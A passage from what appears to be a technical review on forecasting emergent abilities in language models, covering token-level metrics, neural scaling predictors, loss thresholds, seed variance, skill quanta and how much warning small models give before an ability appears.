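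Koh and his co-authors compared the 1-billion-parameter model with a 13-billion-parameter one at 15 points in training, from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion tokens. They fitted a curve from the small model's measurements to the larger model's scores at four-fifths of these points and tested it on the rest. The averages over six benchmarks were:

| Measurement on the small model | R² of the fit | Average error (percentage points) |
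|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or pass@1 | 0.30 | 3.7 |
| Token edit distance | 0.38 | 3.4 |
| Loss on the benchmark's own solution | 0.49 | 5.2 |
| Loss on the stronger model's reasoning | 0.87 | 1.5 |
| The same, with rBridge's weights | 0.87 | 1.4 |

Almost all of the improvement came from changing the text, and the weights added little. Token edit distance, which had smoothed the jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic, was hardly better than accuracy. The probability of the correct final answer was worse, with an R² of 0.19.

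This test is easier than a forecast because the curve was fitted to the larger model's own scores at neighbouring points in training. Those scores rose steadily, so any measurement that changed steadily would fit well. The number of training tokens, which the comparison did not include, might have fitted just as well. The high R² shows that the loss on good reasoning text has little noise, but it is weaker evidence that this loss contains information about the larger model's abilities.

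Koh and colleagues also ran a harder test, fitting the curve on one training dataset and applying it to another. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the second dataset and used it to predict the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. They predicted 8.2% on GSM8K, where the actual score was 8.3%, and 54% on CommonsenseQA, where it was 45%. They also correctly predicted which of the two datasets would be better on all five benchmarks, which would happen by chance about one time in 32.

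### Choosing between training datasets

Comparing only two datasets gives little evidence of how reliable the choice is. *DataDecide* (2025) compares 25 training datasets, with small models and a model of about 1 billion parameters trained on each. It uses the small models to predict which datasets produce the best large models. Decision accuracy is the share of the 300 possible pairs of datasets that a method ranks correctly, and guessing gives 50%.

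When the models were small, the likelihood of the correct answer was at least as good a guide as any other metric in most cases. So was the total likelihood of all the answer options, which doesn't depend on which one is correct. At this stage, the useful signal may just be how familiar a model is with the kind of text in the questions.

Once the small models were within a factor of ten of the target's compute, accuracy and metrics that penalise probability on wrong options tended to become better predictors than both likelihoods. Sometimes the likelihoods became worse predictors as compute increased. A signal that works well for very weak models can therefore stop working once models begin to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

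rBridge did well on this test. With models of 3.7 million parameters, accuracy was no better than guessing at choosing datasets, while rBridge's decision accuracy was up to 27% higher than that of the other methods. It reached 80.8% at best, and the other methods needed at least 100 times as much compute to match its performance. However, the result covers only ARC Challenge and CommonsenseQA. Koh and his co-authors left out the harder benchmarks because scores were too noisy even at the target size.

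### Eighty ways to compare a model with an expert

rBridge needs the stronger model's token probabilities, which the developers of closed models often keep private. Patel and colleagues need only the text of an expert solution, so a person could write it. They run the text through the tested model and combine a measurement $m_t$ at each token with a weight $w_t$:

$$\Phi = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,m_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

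Combining ten measurements with eight weightings gives 80 metrics. One measurement is the ordinary loss, and four record whether the expert's token is among the model's top 1, 2, 3 or 5 predictions. The others are the token's rank, one divided by that rank, the spread of the model's predictions (entropy), the gap between the model's top token and the expert's, and the model's confidence when its top token is wrong. The weightings emphasise different tokens, such as rare ones or those where the model is uncertain.

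Whether a token is in the top five is an all-or-nothing score, like exact match. But a solution contains hundreds of tokens, so the average can rise gradually as more of them enter the top five.

Patel and his co-authors first used the metrics to rank 18 reasoning models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. They selected or trained each method with scores from four benchmarks and 60% of the models, then tested it on the other two benchmarks with all 18 models. The average rank correlations (1 means a perfect ranking) were:

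| Signal | Rank correlation with scores |
|---|---|
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 |
| rBridge | 0.33 |
| One selected metric | 0.54 |
| Combination of three metrics | 0.78 |
| Linear combination of all 80 | 0.81 |

The combination that reached a correlation of 0.81 was trained on benchmark scores, while the loss, at 0.36, needed no training. It is fairer to compare the loss with the single metric, at 0.54. The combinations also need scores from several other benchmarks. When they had only one to learn from, their correlation dropped to between 0.36 and 0.70, depending on how many models were available.

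Ordinary loss on the expert solutions ranked these models badly. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the strength of its correlation with scores was only 0.27, compared with 0.52 for loss on general web text. Schaeffer and colleagues, by contrast, found a close fit within the Pythia family. The 18 models came from different developers and had different kinds of later training, so they probably also wrote out their reasoning in different ways. A strong model can give low probability to an expert's wording because it would phrase the same step differently.

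### Why no metric is best everywhere

The best metric depends on which models are compared. For ranking the 18 reasoning models, the most frequently selected single metric was how often the expert's token was the model's top prediction, with rare tokens weighted more heavily. Nearly all of these models predict common words well, so technical terms and key numbers distinguish them better.

On *DataDecide*, the best metric was how often the expert's token was among the model's top five predictions, with more weight on common tokens. The models had between 4 and 90 million parameters, and most had probably not learned the rare terms at all, so their predictions of common words were more informative. A token helps rank models only if some predict it much better than others, and the useful tokens change as models improve.

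With that metric, the smallest models ordered more than 85% of the dataset pairs correctly, using about 1/100,000 of the target's compute. Comparing small models by benchmark accuracy took about 10,000 times as much compute to do equally well. But this metric appears to be the best of 80 tried on the same pairs, which makes the result look better than it would for a metric chosen beforehand. The metric also beat rBridge at nearly every level of compute, but that comparison used Patel's own reproduction of rBridge with a different expert model.

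It is hard to choose the metric in advance. Patel and his co-authors' best combination of three metrics had a rank correlation of 0.88 when they could use the scores on all six reasoning benchmarks to choose it, and 0.78 when they had to choose without the test benchmarks.

### Forecasting the end of a training run

To forecast accuracy later in a run, the same team chose a metric separately for each benchmark. They fitted a curve for every metric to the first half of the checkpoints available so far and kept the metric whose curve best predicted the second half. They then refitted that curve to all the checkpoints.

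They tested this on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They used checkpoints up to step 80,000 to predict accuracy at step 1.4 million, after about 18 times as much training. Here, 0.01 is an error of one percentage point:

| Benchmark | Metric chosen (expert's token among the top k) | Error from metric | Error from loss | Error from compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Top 5, equal weights | 0.003 | 0.094 | 0.105 |
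| BoolQ | Top 5, uncertain positions | 0.037 | 0.111 | 0.034 |
| SocialIQA | Top 3, rare tokens | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.025 |
| Winogrande | Top 2, rare tokens | 0.010 | 0.078 | 0.018 |
| ARC Challenge | Top 3, tokens the model finds unlikely | 0.022 | 0.131 | 0.071 |
| ARC Easy | Top 3, tokens the model finds likely | 0.049 | 0.001 | 0.036 |
| CommonsenseQA | Top 1, rare tokens | 0.004 | 0.023 | 0.129 |
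| MMLU | Top 2, common tokens | 0.001 | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| OpenBookQA | Top 1, uncertain positions | 0.069 | 0.086 | 0.000 |
| PIQA | One divided by rank, likely tokens | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| Mean | | 0.024 | 0.059 | 0.055 |

The chosen metric had the lowest error on five of the ten benchmarks, loss on three, and compute on two. Its lower mean error comes largely from avoiding large errors. The worst error with a chosen metric was 0.069, compared with 0.131 for loss and 0.129 for compute. Each figure is a single prediction for a single run, so errors of 0.001 or less are partly luck.

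As with the reference-likelihood law, the forecast's inputs matter. For this test, the paper describes curves that predict accuracy from loss or a chosen metric, but it doesn't describe extrapolating the loss or metric to step 1.4 million. Both curves therefore seem to use measurements from the final checkpoint. They can be compared with each other, but only the compute forecast used just the information available at step 80,000.

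A separate experiment extrapolated the metrics. On six hard reasoning benchmarks, curves fitted to data up to training step 350,000 predicted the metrics at step 1.3 million with an average error of 3% of their range over training. This suggests a full forecast is feasible, but Patel and colleagues did not combine the two experiments, so the total error is unknown.

### Letting a network find the pattern

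A neural network could learn which features of the token probabilities matter, without researchers having to choose a metric. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026; a different Hu from the lead author of the PassUntil paper) introduces such a network, called NeuNeu. NeuNeu takes as input the tested model's probabilities for 256,000 tokens of ordinary web text, the model's past accuracy on a task, and the amount of further training the prediction should cover.

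NeuNeu was trained on data from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each scored on 66 tasks. In the tests, it was given accuracy for the first 20% of a new run and predicted the rest. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves that predict accuracy from average loss. NeuNeu also gives each prediction a range meant to contain 80% of the actual scores, and these ranges contained 77.6%.

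The logistic curves had the advantage of using the true average loss at every future checkpoint rather than a forecast. But they were fitted to other training runs and could not adjust to the accuracy already seen in the new one. This limitation mattered most for unfamiliar models. The curves' errors on Pythia and on a model that is not a pure transformer were about four times as large as on repeats of familiar runs with a new seed.

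To find out how much the token probabilities helped, the team trained one version of the network without them and another with only their average. Errors on some of the tasks, in percentage points, were:

| Task | Logistic curve | Accuracy history only | History and average probability | NeuNeu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| PIQA | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| ARC Challenge | 3.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
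| SocialIQA | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| MMLU | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The version without token probabilities came close to NeuNeu on several tasks. Hu and colleagues attribute about 90% of the improvement over logistic curves to the network and the accuracy history, and about 10% to the token probabilities. But on HellaSwag and PIQA, the token probabilities roughly halved the remaining error.

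Adding only the average probability made the forecasts worse than adding nothing on eight of the ten main benchmarks. This supports the idea that averaging discards useful information, but it doesn't show which tokens matter. During training, the network received only the token probabilities from random stretches of text, not the words, so it may have relied on the overall pattern, such as how many tokens the model gave very low probabilities.

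### Scores still at the floor

These methods would be most useful as warnings if they worked while a score was still at its floor. The experiments on *DataDecide* come closest to showing this. The smallest models' accuracy was useless for choosing datasets, but their token-level signals still worked. However, choosing the better dataset is easier than predicting when a score will start to rise, because a method can order two datasets correctly without estimating the scores they will produce.

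In Koh's larger experiments, the small model's accuracy was also uninformative, but the curve relied on scores from the larger model. Nobody has such scores for an ability that no model has yet shown. The Pythia experiments included pass rates so low that an ordinary test would often record them as zero, but like PassUntil, these experiments depended on sampling enough answers to find some successes.

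NeuNeu's average error is little guide to how well it predicts sudden jumps in accuracy. If accuracy has been flat from the start, its history contains almost no information about a later jump, and the published averages do not separate such cases from the others. If accuracy on one of the 66 tasks jumped by 40 points and the network missed it entirely, the average error would rise by at most 0.6 points.

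Patel forecast accuracy only for multiple-choice benchmarks that require little reasoning. For hard reasoning benchmarks, where a base model of this size is most likely to score near the floor, the pretraining experiments extrapolated only the metrics. Those metrics followed smooth curves, but extrapolating them, like extrapolating loss, does not show the metric value at which accuracy will start to rise.

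## Does the likelihood itself ever jump?

In some experiments, the likelihood of the correct answer does jump. Changing the scoring rule can't remove such a jump, and a smooth curve fitted to weaker models won't predict it. But most of these experiments used small models or very narrow tasks, and a graph of probability can make a slow improvement look sudden.

### A threshold in the pretraining loss

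In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and plotted its benchmark scores against its pretraining loss, the average loss on the training text. On eight of the 12 benchmarks, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam test similar to MMLU), GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, all three models' scores stayed at the floor until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

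The team then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The probability of the correct option stayed flat until the loss fell to about the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but before the threshold it was no better than 0.75, the score for giving every option equal probability. A model that puts all its probability on option A for every question gets a Brier score of 1.5. If it learns to spread its probability evenly, its score improves to 0.75, but it gets no better at identifying the correct answers.

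Du and colleagues make the same objection to the LaMDA results whose jumps disappeared when Schaeffer's team switched to the Brier score. If Du and colleagues have guessed correctly how those scores were scaled, only the largest LaMDA model did better than chance.

Scores on MMLU and C-Eval could start flat because models haven't yet learned to answer with a letter, as was probably the case for the OLMo 2 models. But RACE, a reading test with similar prompts, improved from the start, and this explanation can't apply to GSM8K, which has no answer options. Du and colleagues suggest instead that the four benchmarks are harder. The benchmarks' curves bend at the threshold and then climb gradually, so they are stronger evidence of a real flat start than of a sudden jump.

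The loss on correct options alone may show no such floor. Mengzhou Xia and colleagues found that on BIG-Bench this loss improves smoothly for almost every task. Du and colleagues reply that the loss on wrong options falls too, and that the two losses separate only late in training. Someone tracking only the correct options would see steady progress during the flat stretch but couldn't tell when that stretch would end.

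A threshold in loss also implies a threshold in model size. With a fixed amount of training data, suppose the loss is $E + (N_0/N)^{\alpha}$, where E is the irreducible loss. A model reaches a threshold loss η when

$$N = N_0\,(\eta - E)^{-1/\alpha}$$

Forecasting with this formula requires knowing η before any model has crossed it, and the value of 2.2 applies only to this training text and tokeniser.

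*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar threshold in a toy memory task. Larger models gained the ability after fewer training examples, but every model except a "tiny" one gained it at nearly the same loss.

### Runs that split into two groups

A single run at each size can be misleading, because two runs that differ only in their random seed can end very differently. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used 200 seeds at each size, varying the size by the number of layers or attention heads. At many sizes, the runs formed two groups, one that mostly got the longer sums right and one that mostly failed.

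A gradual change in the odds of success can then look like a jump. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 0%, and that the chance of success is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing model sizes. The average score rises steadily from 9% to 81%. But a researcher who trains one model per size has about a one-in-five chance of seeing scores of 0%, 0%, 90%, 90% and 90%. With other seeds, the jump would appear at a different size, or the scores would go up and down.

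The addition runs behaved much like this. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, while the average and the share of runs above 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually. The exception was that successful runs appeared suddenly when models went from two layers to three and, in the experiments on width, at two heads per layer. Models therefore seem to need a minimum size to learn the task, but most runs at that size still failed, so the jump in a typical series of runs came at a larger size.

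Zhao and colleagues also trained 250 models per size to count from one number to another. As the models got wider, the chance that a run succeeded fell and then recovered, which made average accuracy do the same. The successful runs kept improving throughout.

Exact match could split the runs into two groups even if their likelihoods form only one. On a 40-digit answer, a likelihood of 0.90 per digit gives an exact match of 1.5%, and 0.995 gives 82%. To check for this, the team took the highest token loss in each answer and averaged it over the test set. The addition runs still formed two groups. For counting, the failed runs were more spread out, so the split was less clear.

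They found similar splits in a language model. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open half-billion-parameter model, with random weights and trained 80 copies on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When 5% of the data was MMLU, most copies scored near zero. At 10%, one group stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all the copies scored around 25% or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently reached that level with 10% MMLU data.

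Guessing on MMLU gives 25%, so this split is mostly between copies that learned to answer with a valid letter and copies that didn't. The loss on the MMLU answers was also split, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the copies formed a single group (p < 0.001), so the accuracy threshold didn't cause the split. The loss on ordinary training text had a single smooth peak across seeds, so it probably couldn't be used to predict which copies would succeed.

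In a third set of experiments, small models learned to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and a wrong rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb. The two rules give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." With one training mixture, three-layer models formed a single group at about 70% accuracy on such sentences. Six-layer models trained with different random seeds mostly got 100%, but some got 0%, and their losses also fell into two groups.

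### A leap between two checkpoints

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked for jumps during training. They used Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters and ten seeds per size. In the string-copying task, the prompt contained a string once in full and once without its last token, and the model had to supply that token. The other tasks were finishing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people in a sentence received something.

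In the example runs plotted, the probability of the correct token stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The timing of the jump varied between seeds. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned to copy the string, but some smaller ones never did.

To find out what had changed, the team gave the prompt to the first checkpoint that answered correctly and recorded each head's attention pattern, meaning how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. They then gave the same prompt to the previous checkpoint and replaced one head's pattern with the recorded one, leaving the weights unchanged. They did this for each head and ranked the heads by how much the replacement raised the probability of the correct token, leaving out heads that were merely learning to attend to the first token. Replacing the patterns of up to 16 of the top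 heads together recovered most of the missing probability. For copying, one of these heads had learned to attend to the preceding token and another to the token that needed copying.

This is good evidence that attention was the bottleneck, because the previous checkpoint could already produce the right answer once its attention was directed to the right place. It doesn't show how quickly the attention patterns formed. The team also chose the heads using the same prompt it used to measure the recovery, which makes a large effect more likely. Different copying prompts shared only some of their top heads. In the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of top heads overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for randomly chosen heads.

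Different prompts for the same task became solvable at different times, which is one reason the team analysed single prompts. A benchmark average over many prompts would rise more gradually than the curves they show.

### Is there a slow rise in log-probability?

Those curves show probability, which can hide a steady improvement in log-probability. Suppose a token's log-probability rises by 1 nat every 1,000 steps. In the 6,000 steps it takes to go from −9 to −3, the token's probability rises from 0.01% to 5%, which looks nearly flat on a linear scale. Over the next 2,500 steps, the probability climbs to 61%. Someone tracking the log-probability could have seen that rise coming.

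A rise in probability from 1% to 60% between neighbouring checkpoints is a gain of 4.1 nats in log-probability. Whether that is sudden depends on how quickly the log-probability was rising before, which a graph of probability doesn't show. The checkpoints are also far apart. The Pythia models have some very early checkpoints, then one every 1,000 steps, which is about 2 billion training tokens. For an ability that appears at step 5,000, that gap is a fifth of all the training so far, so a smooth rise within it would look vertical.

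Log-probability often improves well before accuracy. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) found that, in small models, the log-probability of correct answers got halfway from its initial to its final value 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy reached 50%. At that halfway point, accuracy was typically between 0 and 15%.

However, early gains in log-probability may have little to do with the ability being tested. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats on a one-digit answer. If it learns only that the answer is a digit, its loss falls to 2.3 nats, nearly four-fifths of the way to zero, but it still can't add. An evaluator could tell from this improvement that the model had learned something about the format, but not that it would learn arithmetic.

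Comparing a correct answer with a plausible wrong one removes much of this problem. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) subtracts the log-probability of an ungrammatical sentence from that of its grammatical counterpart. For most grammatical rules, this margin grew over the same stretch of training as accuracy, while the loss on general text fell smoothly. The margin is continuous and doesn't compress small probabilities towards zero, so the scoring rule can't explain why the margin grew mainly during that stretch. But there was little sign that the margin rose before accuracy did.

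*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports abrupt switches in behaviour that remain when the score is the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one. This rules out a threshold in the score as the cause, but because the score uses plain probabilities, it can still hide slow changes in very small ones.

The clearest case of a jump in log-probability comes from an artificial task in the Baherwani paper. The input is 16 random bits, and each output bit records whether an odd number of three particular input bits are 1. A model that has found only two of the three bits still has a 50% chance of being right, so partial progress doesn't improve its predictions. The loss on each output bit stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, at different times for different bits. In one case, two attention heads went from nearly uniform attention to the right pattern between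 training steps 2,500 and 3,000.

Adding a bonus to the attention scores for the correct positions removed the plateaus, and the model learned the task almost immediately. The drops are in the loss itself, so they can't be an artifact of how the graph was drawn. But the task is an extreme case, because partial knowledge usually lowers the loss on ordinary text.

### How small jumps can make a smooth average

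If individual abilities appear suddenly, it may seem odd that overall loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model learns many separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks. They call these skills quanta. Models learn the most frequently useful ones first, and the share of tokens that need the k-th skill follows a power law:

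$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

If each token needs one skill, and learning that skill always cuts the loss on its tokens by the same amount, the average loss after learning n skills is

$$L_n \approx L_\infty + \text{constant} \times n^{-\alpha}$$

For a simple example, take α = 1, and suppose that a token's loss is 3 nats before the model learns the skill and 0 afterwards:

| Skills learned | Average loss (nats) |
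|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 0.11 |

The loss roughly halves each time the number of skills doubles, following a power law. When the model learns the eighth skill, the likelihood of the tokens that need it jumps from 5% to 100%. But these are only about 1% of all tokens, so the average loss falls by just 0.03 nats. If every skill takes the same number of parameters, the same power law holds for model size.

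Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial dataset of 500 odd-or-even tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. The average loss fell smoothly with model size, data and training time, while the loss on individual tasks dropped abruptly. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) measured this smoothing on 64 similar tasks. The combined loss took 22.6 times as much training to fall as the loss on the median task. Frequent tasks were generally learned earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time of learning.

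They also built tasks from two components, which a model could learn at different times. The answer was always 1 if the first component was 0, and otherwise depended on the second. A model that had learned only the first component could predict the answer with certainty half the time and had to guess the rest, which gives an average loss of half a bit. In one task they highlight, the loss levelled off near this value before dropping to zero. A plateau like this could serve as a warning, but only for someone who knew what the missing component was.

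### Do real language models learn this way?

The evidence from ordinary text is mixed. Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of several Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens, the loss dropped at a single model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on many skills, but acknowledge that a smooth underlying process may be a simpler explanation. They had only one run per size, so some of the sharp drops could also be due to the random seed.

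Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed tokens through training instead. They carried out more than 110 runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion training tokens. To each token's loss, they fitted an S-shaped drop:

$$\ell_i(t) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\,\big[1 - \sigma(\lambda_i(t - \tau_i))\big]$$

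Here σ is the logistic function, τ is the time of the drop, Δ its size and λ its steepness. Many drops came early and fewer and fewer came later, roughly following a power law. The drops had very similar shapes once the team aligned them in time. Combining their average shape with the distribution of drop times closely reproduced the rate at which the overall loss fell.

This is the best evidence so far that smooth loss curves in realistic training contain many localised drops. But an S-curve has one main drop by design, so the fit will show one even for a token that improves in several stages. The good match to the overall loss also doesn't show that each drop was abrupt.

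Loss on the example tokens dropped at similar times in three runs with different seeds, but the timing varied widely in the Pythia experiments. This may be because Wang and colleagues followed tokens from text like the training data, while Baherwani and colleagues wrote prompts that depend on a few specific attention patterns. If so, evaluators could expect reproducible timing for common knowledge but not for every new ability.

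Even a single token's loss can be an average over several skills. In "53", the second half of 1053, the model has to add digits and also carry a 1. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, separate such skills with a method called POLCA. It picks directions in the space of the model's weights along which the loss curves most sharply. For each token x, direction b and step of training, it then estimates how much of the change in loss came from movement in that direction:

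$$\text{change}_b(x) \approx \langle b, \nabla L(x)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t\rangle$$

The first factor is how steeply the token's loss changes along b, and the second is how far the weights θ moved in that direction. The full method adds a correction for curvature. Adding up these changes gives each token a separate loss curve for each direction, and tokens with similar curves probably depend on the same skill.

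The team tried this on a 9-million-parameter model learning three-digit addition. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the carries. At most 51% of the tokens in any of these groups involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best POLCA group. After step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off, 35.5% of the POLCA groups had a breakthrough, but none of the groups based on ordinary loss did.

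The comparison somewhat favours POLCA, which makes separate groups for each of many directions and so has more chances to produce one very pure group. Even so, its carrying group for one leading direction is 90% pure, far purer than any group from the ordinary loss. A 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia had similar hidden breakthroughs, for example in predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

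So the likelihood of a correct token can improve smoothly while one of the skills behind it appears suddenly. POLCA finds such skills only after training, and it needs frequent checkpoints and calculations that take a lot of compute for large models. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting a skill by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. Minniti and colleagues add that the time needed to learn a skill depends on how hard it is to learn given what the model has already learned. Neither quantity is easy to estimate for a skill that no model has shown.

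### Telling the three causes apart

A jump in a benchmark score could come from the scoring rule, from a mixture of successful and failed runs, or from a sudden change within the model. The following test separates them:

| Cause | Log-probabilities within one run | Many seeds at the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | Keep to their earlier trend as the score jumps | One group |
| Mixture over seeds | Depend on whether the run succeeds | Two groups, whose shares shift gradually with size |
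| Change in the model | Start improving much faster in a short window | The faster improvement recurs in successful runs |

An evaluator would first record, for each question, the log-probability of the correct answer and its margin over the most likely wrong answer. The margin matters most on multiple-choice questions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends separating questions by difficulty, because an average can look flat while hard questions improve and easy ones get worse. If a trend fitted before the jump predicts the later log-probabilities, and the scoring rule turns these into the observed scores, the jump needs no further explanation.

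If the trend bends, the next step is to train more runs with different random seeds. Ten runs have a 35% chance of missing a group that makes up a tenth of all runs, and it takes 29 runs to cut that chance below 5%. The runs should also be long enough, because if every run learns the ability suddenly but at a random time, a snapshot halfway through will show two groups even though all the runs would eventually succeed.

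The evaluator can confirm a change within the model by saving checkpoints close together around the bend and transplanting the suspected component into an earlier checkpoint, as Baherwani and colleagues did with attention patterns. Transplanting randomly chosen components gives a baseline, and choosing the heads on one set of prompts and testing them on another avoids exaggerating the effect. More than one cause can apply, since a sudden change that happens in only some runs also produces a mixture.

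Measuring log-probabilities takes little compute even for a very large model, but repeating its training dozens of times takes a lot. A substitute that needs less compute is to give a few layers new random weights and then train the whole model further, as Zhao and colleagues did with Qwen. This can show that an outcome depends on chance, but it may miss differences that would arise earlier in training, because all the copies start with the same pretrained weights in their other layers.

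## How much warning is there across model scales?

When no available model shows an ability, the best published test could predict where it would emerge using models with as little as about a quarter of the compute needed. At the current rate of compute growth, that gives about ten months of warning. Other forecasts have covered much larger gaps, such as OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding scores from models with up to 1,000 times less compute, but they used models that already succeeded some of the time.

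### Three kinds of forecast

If a developer has three models and wants to predict how a larger one will do on a benchmark, the difficulty depends on the three models' scores.

In a rising-score forecast, the smaller models score, say, 30%, 40% and 50%, and the developer extends the curve. Most forecasts from loss to accuracy are like this, and Krajewski and colleagues left out any score less than five points above chance. A developer can use such a forecast to plan a training run, but not to predict that an ability will emerge, because the smaller models already have it.

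Some forecasts rely on very low success rates. For example, three successively larger models might succeed once in 100,000 attempts, once in 10,000 and once in 1,000. An ordinary test would probably score all three at zero, but repeated sampling, as in PassUntil, reveals the trend.

In a floor forecast, all three models score the same as a model without the ability. The developer has no trend to extend, so they have to predict the point of emergence some other way.

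Only tiny-score and floor forecasts give warning of emergence. The boundary between them depends on how many answers the evaluator samples.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* comes close to a floor forecast. It condenses each model's standard benchmark scores into three numbers, which capture about 97% of the variation between models, and fits an S-curve from these numbers to the score on a new task. Curves fitted to weaker models predicted stronger models' scores on word unscrambling, Persian question answering and two kinds of arithmetic. The curves were also accurate for models released after the team had registered its predictions.

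However, some of the weaker models already scored slightly above chance. The curve also requires each stronger model's scores on the standard benchmarks, which nobody has before training the model. Within a model family, the main number of the three rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. A developer could therefore extrapolate that number, but this would add another source of error.

### What finer measurement buys

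If the success rate follows the same power law as before, its negative logarithm falls in proportion to $C^{-a}$, where C is compute. An evaluator who samples more answers can then see an ability earlier, by an amount that depends on a. The negative logarithm is 4.6 at a success rate of 1 in 100 and 11.5 at 1 in 100,000, which is 2.5 times as high. An evaluator who can detect the lower rate therefore gains an extra lead in compute of

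$$\left(\frac{\ln 100{,}000}{\ln 100}\right)^{1/a} = 2.5^{1/a}$$

| Exponent a | Extra lead in compute |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21 times |
| 0.5 | 6 times |
| 0.94 (GPT-3, three-digit addition, above 6.7 billion parameters) | 2.7 times |
| 1.9 (GPT-3, two-digit addition, 6.7 to 13 billion parameters) | 1.6 times |

The GPT-3 exponents come from the earlier fits to parameter count. All the GPT-3 models trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute was roughly proportional to their parameter count.

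The extra lead is shortest for the abilities that emerge fastest, where a warning would be most useful. At the other extreme, Schaeffer and colleagues, in their 2025 work on pass@k, measured an exponent of only 0.12 for single attempts at GSM8K, a rise so slow that it would hardly count as emergent. The formula would give a lead of almost 2,000 times, but the simple law doesn't apply because their fit also included a large constant for irreducible loss.

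Detecting a success rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 answers, compared with 300 for a rate of 1 in 100. Another thousandfold increase in sampling would widen the window by a factor of only 1.6 to the power 1/a, or about 2.6 when a is 0.5. A forecast also needs nonzero success rates from more than one model. If a developer's models are four times apart in compute, a sixfold window contains only one or two of them.

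In the Pythia tests, Schaeffer's team also measured how far such fits can extrapolate on GSM8K. For one or 100 attempts per problem, the forecasts became reliable once the fit included a checkpoint within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute, and the error in the negative logarithm of the pass rate then levelled off at around 10%. For a true pass rate of 2%, an error of that size would mean a forecast of about 1.4% or 3%. For 10,000 attempts, the checkpoint had to be within a factor of about 30.

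All of this assumes that the success rate keeps following the same law. Hu and colleagues found faster growth than the law predicts on five of their eight unusual tasks, and an ability that improves this way will appear earlier than forecast. If the likelihood stays flat and then jumps, even a measurement with perfect resolution gives no warning, because the small models show no progress to detect.

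Chance differences between training runs cause a further problem, since a developer usually trains only one model at each size. In both *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* and *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, models trained from some random seeds learned a task at sizes where others failed. Training a small model many times could therefore give warning of an ability that a typical run of that size doesn't show. Developers can afford these repeated runs for small models, but not for models near the frontier.

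### Finetuning models that are still at the floor

Schaeffer and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on multiple-choice benchmarks, mention the claim that nobody can reliably forecast performance on a task until some model does better than chance. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tested this claim by trying to predict, using only models that still failed, when a model would succeed in the few-shot setting, with only a handful of solved examples in the prompt to help it.

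Their method relies on finetuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task. A finetuned model starts to succeed at an earlier stage of pretraining than one given only a few examples in its prompt (the few-shot case), and more finetuning data moves this point of emergence earlier still. The team finetuned weak models on less and less data, tracked how the point of emergence moved towards stronger models, and extrapolated to the few-shot case.

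They measured a model's strength by its pretraining loss L, because models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well, even after finetuning. They described performance as flat until the loss falls to a threshold E, then rising in a straight line:

$$\text{performance} = A \cdot \max(E - L,\ 0) + B$$

Here B is the floor and A is the slope. The threshold depends on D, the number of finetuning examples:

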